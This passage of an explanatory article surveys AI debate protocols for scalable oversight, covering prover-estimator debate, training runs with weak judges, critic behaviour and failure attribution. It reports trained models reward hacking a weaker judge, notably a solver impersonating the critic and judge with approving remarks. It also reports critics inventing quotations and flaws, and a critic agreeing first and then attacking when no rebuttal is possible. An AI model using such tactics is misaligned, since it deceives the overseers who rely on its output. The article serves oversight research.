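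The credit becomes much more local if B estimates well. Against the B used in the soundness proof, A's rewards after the start average almost zero whatever A does, so the starting reward alone shows whether A's answer was right. A trainer could then credit the answer using only that reward and ignore the noise from later rounds. Against a B that consistently underrates true claims, the same shortcut would penalize A for correct answers, because it ignores the later rewards that make up for the low starting one. Temporal-difference methods have the same weakness, since they correct each prediction using the next one, which may itself be wrong.

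In return, the protocol no longer locates the fault. The judge still checks only one small item, but in the debate about N that item is a true statement nine times out of ten. B holds A's expected reward to zero without anyone learning which interval contains the factor. Recursive debate made B's success depend on a local fault, which is how obfuscation defeated it.

Human judges can also be inconsistent. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people always find claims with a negative tone improbable. A writes and chooses the subclaims, so it could arrange for the human answers to contradict each other. B would then lose for disagreeing with either the judge or itself. Irving replied that systematic bias can make even the fully expanded argument unsafe, before training is even considered.

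### Arguments that hang on one delicate step

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of an argument with high ρ, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. In another comment, Barnes wrote that the new protocol does not solve her original examples of obfuscated arguments. She had asked how to tell honest arguments with many essential steps from dishonest ones, although a protocol can always stay safe by ignoring both. She was commenting on the earlier definition of stability, which excluded all such arguments. The corrected definition allows them with a large ρ, but then the reward for honesty is as small as in recursive debate.

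A debater can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if enough independent evidence supports each basic claim, majority votes over that evidence produce a stable argument. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. If ten studies all use the same faulty dataset, a vote among them is no more reliable than one study, and the safety guarantee fails. The paper also suggests that debaters could in future prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

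Li and colleagues show that the difficulty with delicate arguments is not specific to this protocol. They treat human judgement as a black box that answers one question at a time, and they combine the judge and an honest B into a single checker that sees the whole argument tree. If every decomposition in a tree of d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ and each leaf is a different question, a checker that errs at most 10 percent of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d answers. For an argument with four essential subclaims at each of five levels, that is 820 of the 1,024 leaves. Halving can use a single judgement only because B runs the entire computation first.

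Their own protocol for the same class of problems doesn't use probability estimates. A states which subclaims are true. If B can show that the decomposition is more sensitive than ρ allows, A loses immediately. Otherwise, B picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. In the example of the studies, B picks evenly among those that A says are supportive. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of those are not supportive, so B continues with a false statement at least one time in four. Over d rounds, B catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

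This guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only a good average over many. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to be easier to train than a Stackelberg equilibrium. The most useful feature for credit assignment may be that B has almost nothing left to learn. It needs a calculation and a source of random numbers, so nobody has to work out which of its choices lost the debate.

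A's side is less satisfactory. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is only one in 1,024 per debate. When B does reach a false leaf, that single result doesn't show whether A lied in its opening answer or answered correctly and made a mistake four levels down.

### Training language models on the protocol

Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first to train language models on prover-estimator debate from start to finish. We can learn little about the round rewards from its failure, because the experiment used different rewards. The estimator learned from a label on every subclaim, with stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, in place of the human judge. Its penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the label (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover earned rewards, calculated from the labelled transcript,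 for exposing bad estimates and for decompositions that led to correct answers. No published experiment appears to have trained language models with the rewards that the theorems assume.

Training updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, following the advice to let the estimator adapt first. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, with no upward trend. The prover hardly changed from its starting policy, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

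B received a label on every subclaim, which is about as local as credit for an estimator can be, so slow credit assignment can't explain why it failed to improve. The transcripts point to more basic problems. In one debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim and the next had no direct connection to the first, while B's estimates stayed near 0.5 throughout. The labels were also noisy. A difference between B's successive estimates is meaningful only if the subclaims bear on the claim above them, and the training didn't directly reward the prover for making subclaims that do.

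Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test the protocol's resistance to obfuscation. They propose first training the estimator on a cleaned set of subclaims, then training the prover only once the estimator's probabilities are reliable.

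## Training debaters in free text

Guan and Hou's estimator hardly improved even with a label on every subclaim. Free-text debates usually provide only one verdict on the whole exchange, but several experiments have trained debaters this way with some success. With only a verdict, any information about which turn mattered has to come from how the trainer samples and compares debates.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, argued for assigned answers to questions about a short story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

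The method already compared single speeches. In each debate, one debater wrote two versions of its first speech and, for each of those, two versions of its second speech, which gave four endings. A second speech's score was the judge's confidence in that debater's side at the end of the debate, and a first speech's score was the average of the scores of the two second speeches that followed it. The second speeches mattered little. The judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutations influenced the verdict.

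### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and let Alice choose her own answer. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and the judge can solve about two thirds of them on its own. The debating model starts slightly below that level but soon passes it, so the judge becomes the weaker of the two.

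Alice and Bob each reason privately and then write a response. The judge sees only the written responses and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times on every debate, and each player's reward is its share of the votes. Every problem has a known answer, but the debate runs use it only to measure progress.

The researchers compared debate with two ways of training Alice without a critic. In one, the judge read only her solution. In the other, an automatic check against the known answer replaced the judge.

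| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | 3 |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% | 4 |
| Alice alone, rewarded for the right answer | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the right answers, but this is a gain of only about two percentage points. The four debate runs had different prompts and word limits, and the 77.3 percent comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

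The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. When Alice trained without a critic, her accuracy fell while her reward from the judge kept rising. This is called reward hacking, where a model gets better at earning the reward without getting better at the task. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

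The paper measures the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If Alice then learns to persuade the judge to accept 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 85 to 72 percent, but its MCC drops to 0.20. The MCC fell steadily in the runs without a critic, but took much longer to decline under debate.

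One transcript from late in the runs without a critic shows how Alice won votes with wrong answers. In the problem, a boss delivers letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and a secretary always types the letter on top of the pile. By lunchtime letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 had yet to arrive and would be typed first, so the orders could differ only in which of the first seven letters remained, and she answered 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, and the right answer is 704. Alice followed her solution with approving remarks in the names of Bob and the judge, and the judge accepted the solution. About 90 percent of Alice's solutions contained such impersonation when training was 30 percent complete. Meanwhile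 the judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. They also had Alice and Bob play against earlier and later versions of each other. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training, and Alice after about 40 percent.

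### Sampling one turn several times

To train every turn of a debate with a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, Kenton and colleagues use a method they call prefix-then-diverge. For each problem it works like this:

1. The training program picks one turn at random.
2. The current policy writes each earlier turn once. These turns then stay fixed.
3. The policy writes several versions of the chosen turn.
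4. The policy continues each version to the end of the debate, writing each later turn once, and the judge votes on every ending.
5. The update makes the better versions of the chosen turn more likely and the worse ones less likely. It doesn't adjust any other turn.

Suppose Alice has given a wrong solution, the program picks Bob's critique, and Bob writes four versions of it. Alice writes one rebuttal to each. Google's training algorithm is proprietary, so the example assumes that it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, as is common. The values in the second and third columns are invented, and a real trainer would not know them.

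| Bob's critique | Average reward over many endings | Advantage | Reward this time | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the error clearly | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.500 | +0.0625 |
| Points vaguely to the error | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.750 | +0.3125 |
| Quibbles about the wording of the problem | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.375 | −0.0625 |
| Concedes | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.125 | −0.3125 |

The clear explanation happened to meet an unusually good rebuttal, so this time the vague one got more credit. Over many such groups, the multiplier settles on the right order. The reward Rᵢ of critique aᵢ averages Q(s, aᵢ), the expected result after that critique. The group average R̄ consists of Rᵢ itself and the rewards of the other n − 1 critiques, which average V(s). The expected multiplier is therefore

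E[Rᵢ − R̄ | s, aᵢ] = (1 − 1/n) A(s, aᵢ)

With four critiques, it is three quarters of the advantage. This factor is the same for every critique, so it changes only the size of the update.

In the holiday debate, the method might pick Bob's last turn. Bob would then write several replies to the passport objection, and those that mention the expedited service would do better than the remark about beaches. His earlier choice of Bali would be part of the fixed text, so the update would not penalise it.

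Holding the earlier turns fixed removes their noise, but the later turns and the judge's votes still add some. If each of the eight votes is an independent coin toss, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The votes are the only source of noise for a rebuttal, since it ends the debate. A solution's average vote also depends on how good the one critique and one rebuttal that follow it happen to be.

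The method also needs more text per trained turn. With three turns and four versions, the policy writes nine turns on average to train four. An update with a single verdict trains all twelve turns of four ordinary debates. The judge casts 32 votes in both cases. In a 20-turn debate, training four versions of one turn would take about 52 turns on average.

Prefix-then-diverge estimates advantage under the current policies, so a critique that Alice can't currently rebut scores well even if a perfect rebuttal exists. It also compares only versions of a single turn, so it doesn't identify the decisive turn of a debate. To find that turn, a trainer would have to branch the same debate at every turn and see where the average result changed from a likely win to a likely loss.

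It is hard to tell how much the method contributed to the results, because Kenton and colleagues report no run that used a single shared reward for every turn instead. Their main result also comes from debates with only a solution and a critique, where each player has one turn and there is no credit to divide between a player's turns. The problem of dividing credit between the lines of the solution remains. Bob may point to the one false line in Alice's argument, but the update still gives every line of that argument the same multiplier.

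Training can therefore identify which parts of a solution deserve credit only by averaging over many problems, and this may favour the wrong habits. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, Alice's reward rose faster on the training problems in the runs without a critic, and her accuracy on new problems was worse. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same from problem to problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. A phrase that sways the judge on every problem would then be rewarded more often than a correct step, which might earn credit on only one.

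Averaging also removes habits that lower the reward on most problems. In one set of runs, the prompt told Alice to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. Training still brought her accuracy close to the usual peak, both with and without a critic. Deliberately answering wrongly lowers the reward on most problems, so one number per solution was enough for Alice to unlearn it.

### What the critic learned

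The usual prompt told Bob to find the one error that made Alice's final answer wrong, or to confirm the answer if it was right. The judge didn't require Bob to localise the error, however, and Bob earned reward only when votes went against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later. An alternative prompt that simply asked for the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour.

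In some of the late critiques, Bob usefully pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, which convinced the judge. In others, he complained that the problem was ambiguous, for example about whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints won a few votes but seldom a majority.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the judge favoured long critiques, so Bob's critiques kept growing until he won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the post by Kenton and colleagues that accompanies the paper. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also leave Bob less room to explain a subtle error. The post attributes Bob's advantage to going second. He can tailor his critique to a solution he has already read, whereas Alice has to write a solution that will stand up to any critique.

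Even with the limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues compare his role to a highly motivated defence lawyer's and accept that he may lie. After training, they keep only Alice's first turn, so Bob's critiques matter only through their effect on her reward. But if Bob invents a flaw in a correct solution and the judge believes him, the update pushes Alice away from the right answer.

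Bob also has to keep learning. In preliminary runs with a critic that didn't train, results were no better than without any critic.

To see how much the judge relied on the debate, the researchers weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could then hardly solve the problems itself. The judge stayed reliable longest when the debate included a rebuttal, less long with only a critique, and least long with no critic. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, her accuracy was almost as high as it had been with the standard judge and only a critique. The rebuttal had made no difference with the standard judge.

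The transcripts from the weakened judge are less encouraging. Bob regularly made up quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge. A made-up quotation is a very local falsehood, since anyone can check it by searching the solution, but no rule of the debate makes the judge do so. When Alice had a rebuttal, she answered with capital letters and accusations of her own, though the judge then focused more on the mathematics.

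### Agreeing first and attacking last

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which the critic harmed the judge's reliability more. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Because the Qwen model could solve most of them, the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the shorter version of the debate, a proposer gave a solution and a critic responded. In the longer version, the proposer could then reply, and the critic spoke last.

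For each problem, training ran eight debates from the beginning. The proposer's multiplier in a debate was its reward minus the average reward of the eight proposers, and the critic's was calculated the same way from the eight critics. Comparing players only with others in the same role reduces noise, since the two roles may have very different chances of winning. But a player with two turns got the same multiplier for both.

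The share of correct proposals rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of the debate did better than a proposer trained without a critic and worse than one trained on the right answers. When the judge was instead a copy of the debaters' own model, these differences largely disappeared. The comparison is weak evidence that debate caused the improvement, because all the published curves come from one random seed and the experimenters had spent more time on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the proposer alone.

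In the longer debates, the Llama judge's reliability dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then emphatically condemn the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer respond. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

A critic that wins by agreeing first and attacking last gets equal credit for both turns, so the reward can't show whether the agreement contributed. It may have helped by giving the proposer nothing to rebut, or the final attack may have been enough to win without it. Prefix-then-diverge could test this by sampling several opening critiques of the same solution, some friendly and some hostile, and comparing how the debates end.

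Proposals kept improving while the judge got worse. This is possible because the multiplier depends on how a proposal does compared with others on the same problem, so correct solutions can still do better even if the judge rejects nearly everything. Suppose half the proposals are correct, and the judge accepts 10 percent of the correct ones and 2 percent of the wrong ones. If acceptance is worth 1, the average reward is 0.06, so the multiplier averages +0.04 for correct proposals and −0.04 for wrong ones. If the judge accepted 90 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones, the averages would be +0.30 and −0.30, so the poor judge still favors correct proposals, but much more weakly.

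### When a located flaw is not enough

Bob's early plateau in the Google experiment could mean that he couldn't recognise wrong solutions, or that he recognised them but couldn't convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing Alice and training Bob with the right answers. They rewarded him in one version for correctly classifying her solution as right or wrong, and in the other when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading what he wrote.

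Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and convincing the judge also required him to defend correct solutions, which he never has to do in an ordinary debate. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy, or that the judge may have been too reluctant to change its mind. If the judge is stubborn, Bob's critiques earn similar rewards, so local credit provides little training signal. For example, when Alice gets seven votes out of eight whatever Bob writes, all his critiques earn 0.125, and even a perfect comparison between them gives each one a multiplier of zero.

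Learning to classify solutions also doesn't mean Bob can locate their errors. He might recognise that an answer looks implausible without knowing which line is wrong, much as a primality test can show that a number is composite without finding a factor.

A critique that names the right line may still not settle the debate, because the judge rules on Alice's final answer, and an argument with a mistake in it can still reach the correct answer. Once Bob has exposed the mistake, the judge can no longer trust Alice's argument and may have to work out the answer itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is much harder than confirming a single error and removes part of debate's theoretical advantage. In doubly efficient debate, when A writes out a full transcript, one false step loses the game even if the answer is right, so the judge never needs to know the answer.

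One of the published debates shows the judge doing this extra work. Alice had to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8. She derived a lower bound of about 3.62 for one of them, assumed that it could actually take that value, and got a product of about 15.86. In a critique limited to 100 words, Bob wrote that no permitted numbers give the value 3.62. The judge confirmed this fairly early. It then tried one method after another to find the true minimum, without success, before ruling for Bob. (The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.)

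The judge could have stopped sooner, because Bob had also said that Alice's product was impossible, and an impossible value can't be the minimum. If Bob had said only that Alice hadn't proved her value was attainable, the judge would have had good reason to continue, because an unproved answer may still be right. In this kind of debate, finding a flaw in an argument settles the verdict only if the flaw also rules out the answer.

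Dividing Alice's solution into small pieces didn't help by itself. In a run without Bob, Kenton and colleagues had her write short numbered steps so the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked below that of the ordinary run without Bob and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format left less of the model's capacity for mathematics, though they didn't study the transcripts in detail. The format resembles the full transcript of doubly efficient debate, but there was no opponent to name a step and no rule that one false step loses the debate. The judge still had to read the whole solution and decide whether the final answer was correct. The paper reports no run in which Alice numbered her steps and Bob had to name the false one.

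## Whether a critic narrows the judge's task to one flaw

A critic writing free text may name one bad line or complain about everything at once, and some designers deliberately allowed both. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic expected that judging the whole exchange would make debate less brittle, but would also make some questions very laborious or even impossible to resolve.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal hope that critics will narrow the dispute. If the critic directs the judge to one part of a large problem, the judge can test a claim about that part as a proxy for the claim about the whole problem.

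A critic can narrow the judge's task to one flaw because one flaw is enough to refute a program or a proof. A program is correct only if it gives the right output for every valid input, so one failing input proves it wrong. Similarly, one invalid step makes a proof invalid, although the theorem may still be true. Refuting a criticism rules out only the flaw that the critic alleged. If the critic says that a program fails on the input 7 and the judge finds that it doesn't, the program may still fail on 8. Likewise, a failed challenge to a written-out transcript clears only the challenged step.

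### Five pairs of models

In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a stronger model proposes an answer and a weaker one judges whether it is right. Before the judge decides, a copy of the stronger model acts as critic. It reads the answer, decides whether to agree, and argues for its decision. In the comparison setup, called consultancy, the proposer defends its answer to the judge with no critic present. Nobody trained the models for these roles.

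The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, with solutions checked by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must work out a rule from example grids and predict a new grid exactly. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages separate scores for right and wrong answers so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything. If 70 of 100 answers are right, accepting all of them gives 70 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

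| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points | Judge's error rate without and with a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 19.5%, 12.1% | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 19.2%, 8.3% | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 30.3%, 19.3% | 100%, 100% |
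| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 18.1%, 16.9% | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 23.6%, 22.4% | 67%, 53% |

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at classifying answers than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairs that improved and failed in the other two. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at writing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

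Five pairs are too few to separate the two conditions, but a further test supports the first. When Qwen3.5-122B judged debates between copies of itself, the gain from adding a critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because this judge already did well without one. The smaller Qwen judge's gain also depends on the prompt, and was 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, both debaters could win, so the critic had no reason to attack a correct answer. A reader commented that the setup was a scaffolded grader rather than adversarial debate, and the authors agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The results therefore don't show what a critic would do if it were rewarded only for objecting, as in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues.

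Exchanges after the critic's opening message added almost nothing. In the three pairs that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with or without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Arnesen and colleagues likewise found that their judge gained little from refutations.

### What the critics pointed out

The paper doesn't count how often a critic named a specific, checkable flaw. It does report how often the critic agreed with right and wrong answers, which is enough to calculate what its opinion was worth:

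| Critic | Wrong answers it objected to | Answers that were right | Right, if the critic agreed | Right, if the critic objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73% | 74% | 91% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 63% | 88% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 49% | 61% | 74% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 47% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 63% | 65% | 81% | 33% |

The critic's objections were usually more informative to the judge than its agreement. Opus 4.6 endorsed about half of the wrong answers, so its agreement raised the chance that an answer was right from 61 percent to only 74 percent. An objection lowered that chance from 61 percent to 8 percent.

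Not all of the improvement came from finding flaws. Opus 4.5 was too strict a judge when it saw only the answer, and the critic's opening message mostly made it more willing to accept answers. With that message, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

In the transcripts, judges also narrow the task themselves. In the paper's main example of success, a program has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejects s only if it is below n. The judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the program produced a tree with a total of 5, and ruled against it.

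The paper's commentary describes the critic as arguing from the bound 2n − 1, but in the full transcript the critic works out that bound while planning its first speech, recalls an instruction to keep defending its position, and then argues that the program is right. The proposer's next speech plays down the same problem, so the critic's planning had apparently leaked into the debate. In the matching ARC example, the critic suspects that the proposer wrongly copied the input into a second corner of the grid. The critic then drops this objection and agrees, but the judge returns to the objection and confirms it.

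Naming a flaw clearly doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly said that a program fails for n = 0, where it prints 4 instead of 1. The judge made up a special case for 0 that the code doesn't contain and dismissed the objection with 99 percent confidence.

Critics also report flaws that don't exist. One traced a correct program but skipped the line that lowers a counter, so it got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace. Running the code would have shown the real output, but the judge could only read the code.

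### Searching for a stronger critique

If a single good objection can settle a debate, searching for one should help. Arcadia Alignment tested this on 28 programming problems, ARC puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged each solution-critique pair by giving a probability that the solution was right.

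The researchers imitated training with best-of-n selection, which draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. If N solutions have ranks from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of keeping the one with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution is selected about 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a random draw. The critic's selection works the same way but favours critiques that lower the judge's score. The proposer then selects among solutions by their average score against that critic.

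Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval raised the judge's scores but made solutions to the programming and Lean problems less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic lowered the scores and raised accuracy. Letting the critic select the best of its ten critiques brought no statistically significant further gain on average.

The average hides differences between problems. Selection did help on five of the ten programming problems, because the stronger critiques included a counterexample. One of these problems asks how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a star with N arms of length M. The proposed formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1), gives 6 for two arms of length 1. A weak critique used this case as a test but miscalculated the true value as 6 too, so the formula appeared to match. The judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being right with this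 critique, and zero with a stronger one that gave the true value as 4.

The true value is 5. The first step always reaches one end of the star, and each two-step trip from there has an even chance of finishing at the other end, so reaching the other end takes four more steps on average. The strong critique therefore included a real failing input but gave the wrong value for it. The judge had to answer in one word, without reasoning, so it probably reacted to the claim of a counterexample rather than checking it.

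On another problem, even the strongest critique found no counterexample, so it located the faulty code without showing the judge that the fault mattered. The program is meant to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine that reaches a given capacity. The critic correctly flagged the search method as suspect, since it can discard the best mix because costs rise in jumps, but the program gave the right answer on every example the critic tried. A small counterexample does exist. Suppose the target is 10 units a day, a large machine makes 10 units and costs 20, and a small one makes 1 unit and costs 1. Ten small machines would cost 10, but the program returns one large machine for 20.

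A critic that searches harder also finds more false objections that persuade the judge. Suppose a random critique convinces the judge to reject a wrong solution 30 percent of the time. With ten independent attempts, at least one succeeds 97 percent of the time. If a critique of a right solution succeeds only 3 percent of the time, ten attempts raise that to 26 percent, and the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and right solutions widens from 27 points to 71. But if false objections succeed 20 percent of the time, ten attempts lead the judge to reject 89 percent of right solutions, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. A stronger critic therefore helps most when the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

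A follow-up analysis in the comments is consistent with this. Most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems when the proposer could also reply.

The order of the objections can matter too. Sonnet 4.6 wrote its critiques without thinking privately first, so it often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. The researchers observed that the judge had become suspicious of the critic by then.

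### Judges who start out wrong

Locating a flaw helps only if the judge will change its mind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether judges do so, using questions about ten scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic airliners and nuclear fusion. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again.

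People improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, but they didn't improve when a single adviser argued for one assigned statement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

The researchers also planted false beliefs about the subject in the AI judges' instructions to see whether the judges would give them up. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 17 to 6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 4 to 20 percent.

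This may be partly because the judges were following instructions, which were to answer from the assigned perspective but abandon it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The study also didn't rate individual arguments, so it can't show how often a judge heard a decisive point and ignored it. And these questions depend on facts about the world. A claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s is short and specific, but the judge can't confirm it by working through the transcript, as they could with a failing input.

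### Real flaws in right answers

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments because, in their pilot debates as in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, a flawed argument could still end in the right answer. In one pilot debate, the proposer had to maximise a ratio over a family of sequences. It assumed that the best sequence decreases linearly, and the critic accepted this without a proof, but the final number was correct.

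Models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps on olympiad problems the researchers had collected from the preceding few months, so remembering published answers does not fully explain this.

A confirmed failing input proves that a program is wrong, but a confirmed flaw in the reasoning behind an answer is only evidence against the answer. Suppose 70 percent of answers are right, and a critic can find a real flaw in the reasoning behind 40 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones. After the judge confirms a flaw, the answer still has a 51 percent chance of being right.

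Even a failing test shows that a program is wrong only if the test is correct. Elasky and colleagues found possible problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming problems. One task was to return a series of dates, including both the start and end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten dates, but the test required nine. A critic could truthfully say that a program returning ten dates would fail the test, even though the program followed the instructions.

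One proposal for mathematics is to grade each solution against a rubric, a list of points it has to establish. A critic who shows that the solution misses one of those points has refuted something the judge is grading, even if the final number is correct.

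## Assigning credit to turns that nothing marks

When neither the protocol nor a critic identifies the turn that lost a debate, a trainer can still search the transcript for it. Most research on this problem, known as failure attribution, is about teams of AI agents that fail at a shared task.

### Naming the step that caused a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by what would have happened without it. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust everything after it accordingly. Call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step t is a decisive error if

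Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. That step can be a mistake the team could still have repaired, because the later steps are corrected too. Value under best play would fall only at the step that made repair impossible.

In a debate, one side's failure is the other's success, so the definition must also specify whose failure counts. Bob lost the holiday debate although Bali was the better destination. If failure means that Bob loses, the decisive error is his remark about the beaches. If failure means that the judge accepts a wrong answer, the earliest decisive error is Alice's choice of Alaska, even though she won.

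The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 agent teams on practical research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the failures, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and have up to 130 steps.

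GPT-4o then tried to find the errors in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time until it saw a mistake, and by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best average accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step. In a two-player debate the verdict already says who lost, so only the second figure matters, and random guessing would have scored 11.6 percent. These averages include runs in which GPT-4o saw the right answer to the question. Without it, accuracy at naming the step was lower, but newer systems do much better:

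| Failures | Random guess | Best method in the 2025 paper | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically assembled teams | 19.1% | 16.6% | 55.2% |
| Magentic-One | 4.2% | 8.8% | 31.0% |

The 55.2 percent comes from Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their system draws a graph of which steps reused earlier work, then follows the error backwards through it. Opus 5, the model their system used, scored 46.4 percent when it only read the log. The 31.0 percent comes from Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, whose method checks whether each step faithfully used the information it received. It got 18 of 58 logs right, one more than Bakish and colleagues' system. A plain binary search with Guo and colleagues' model did equally well.

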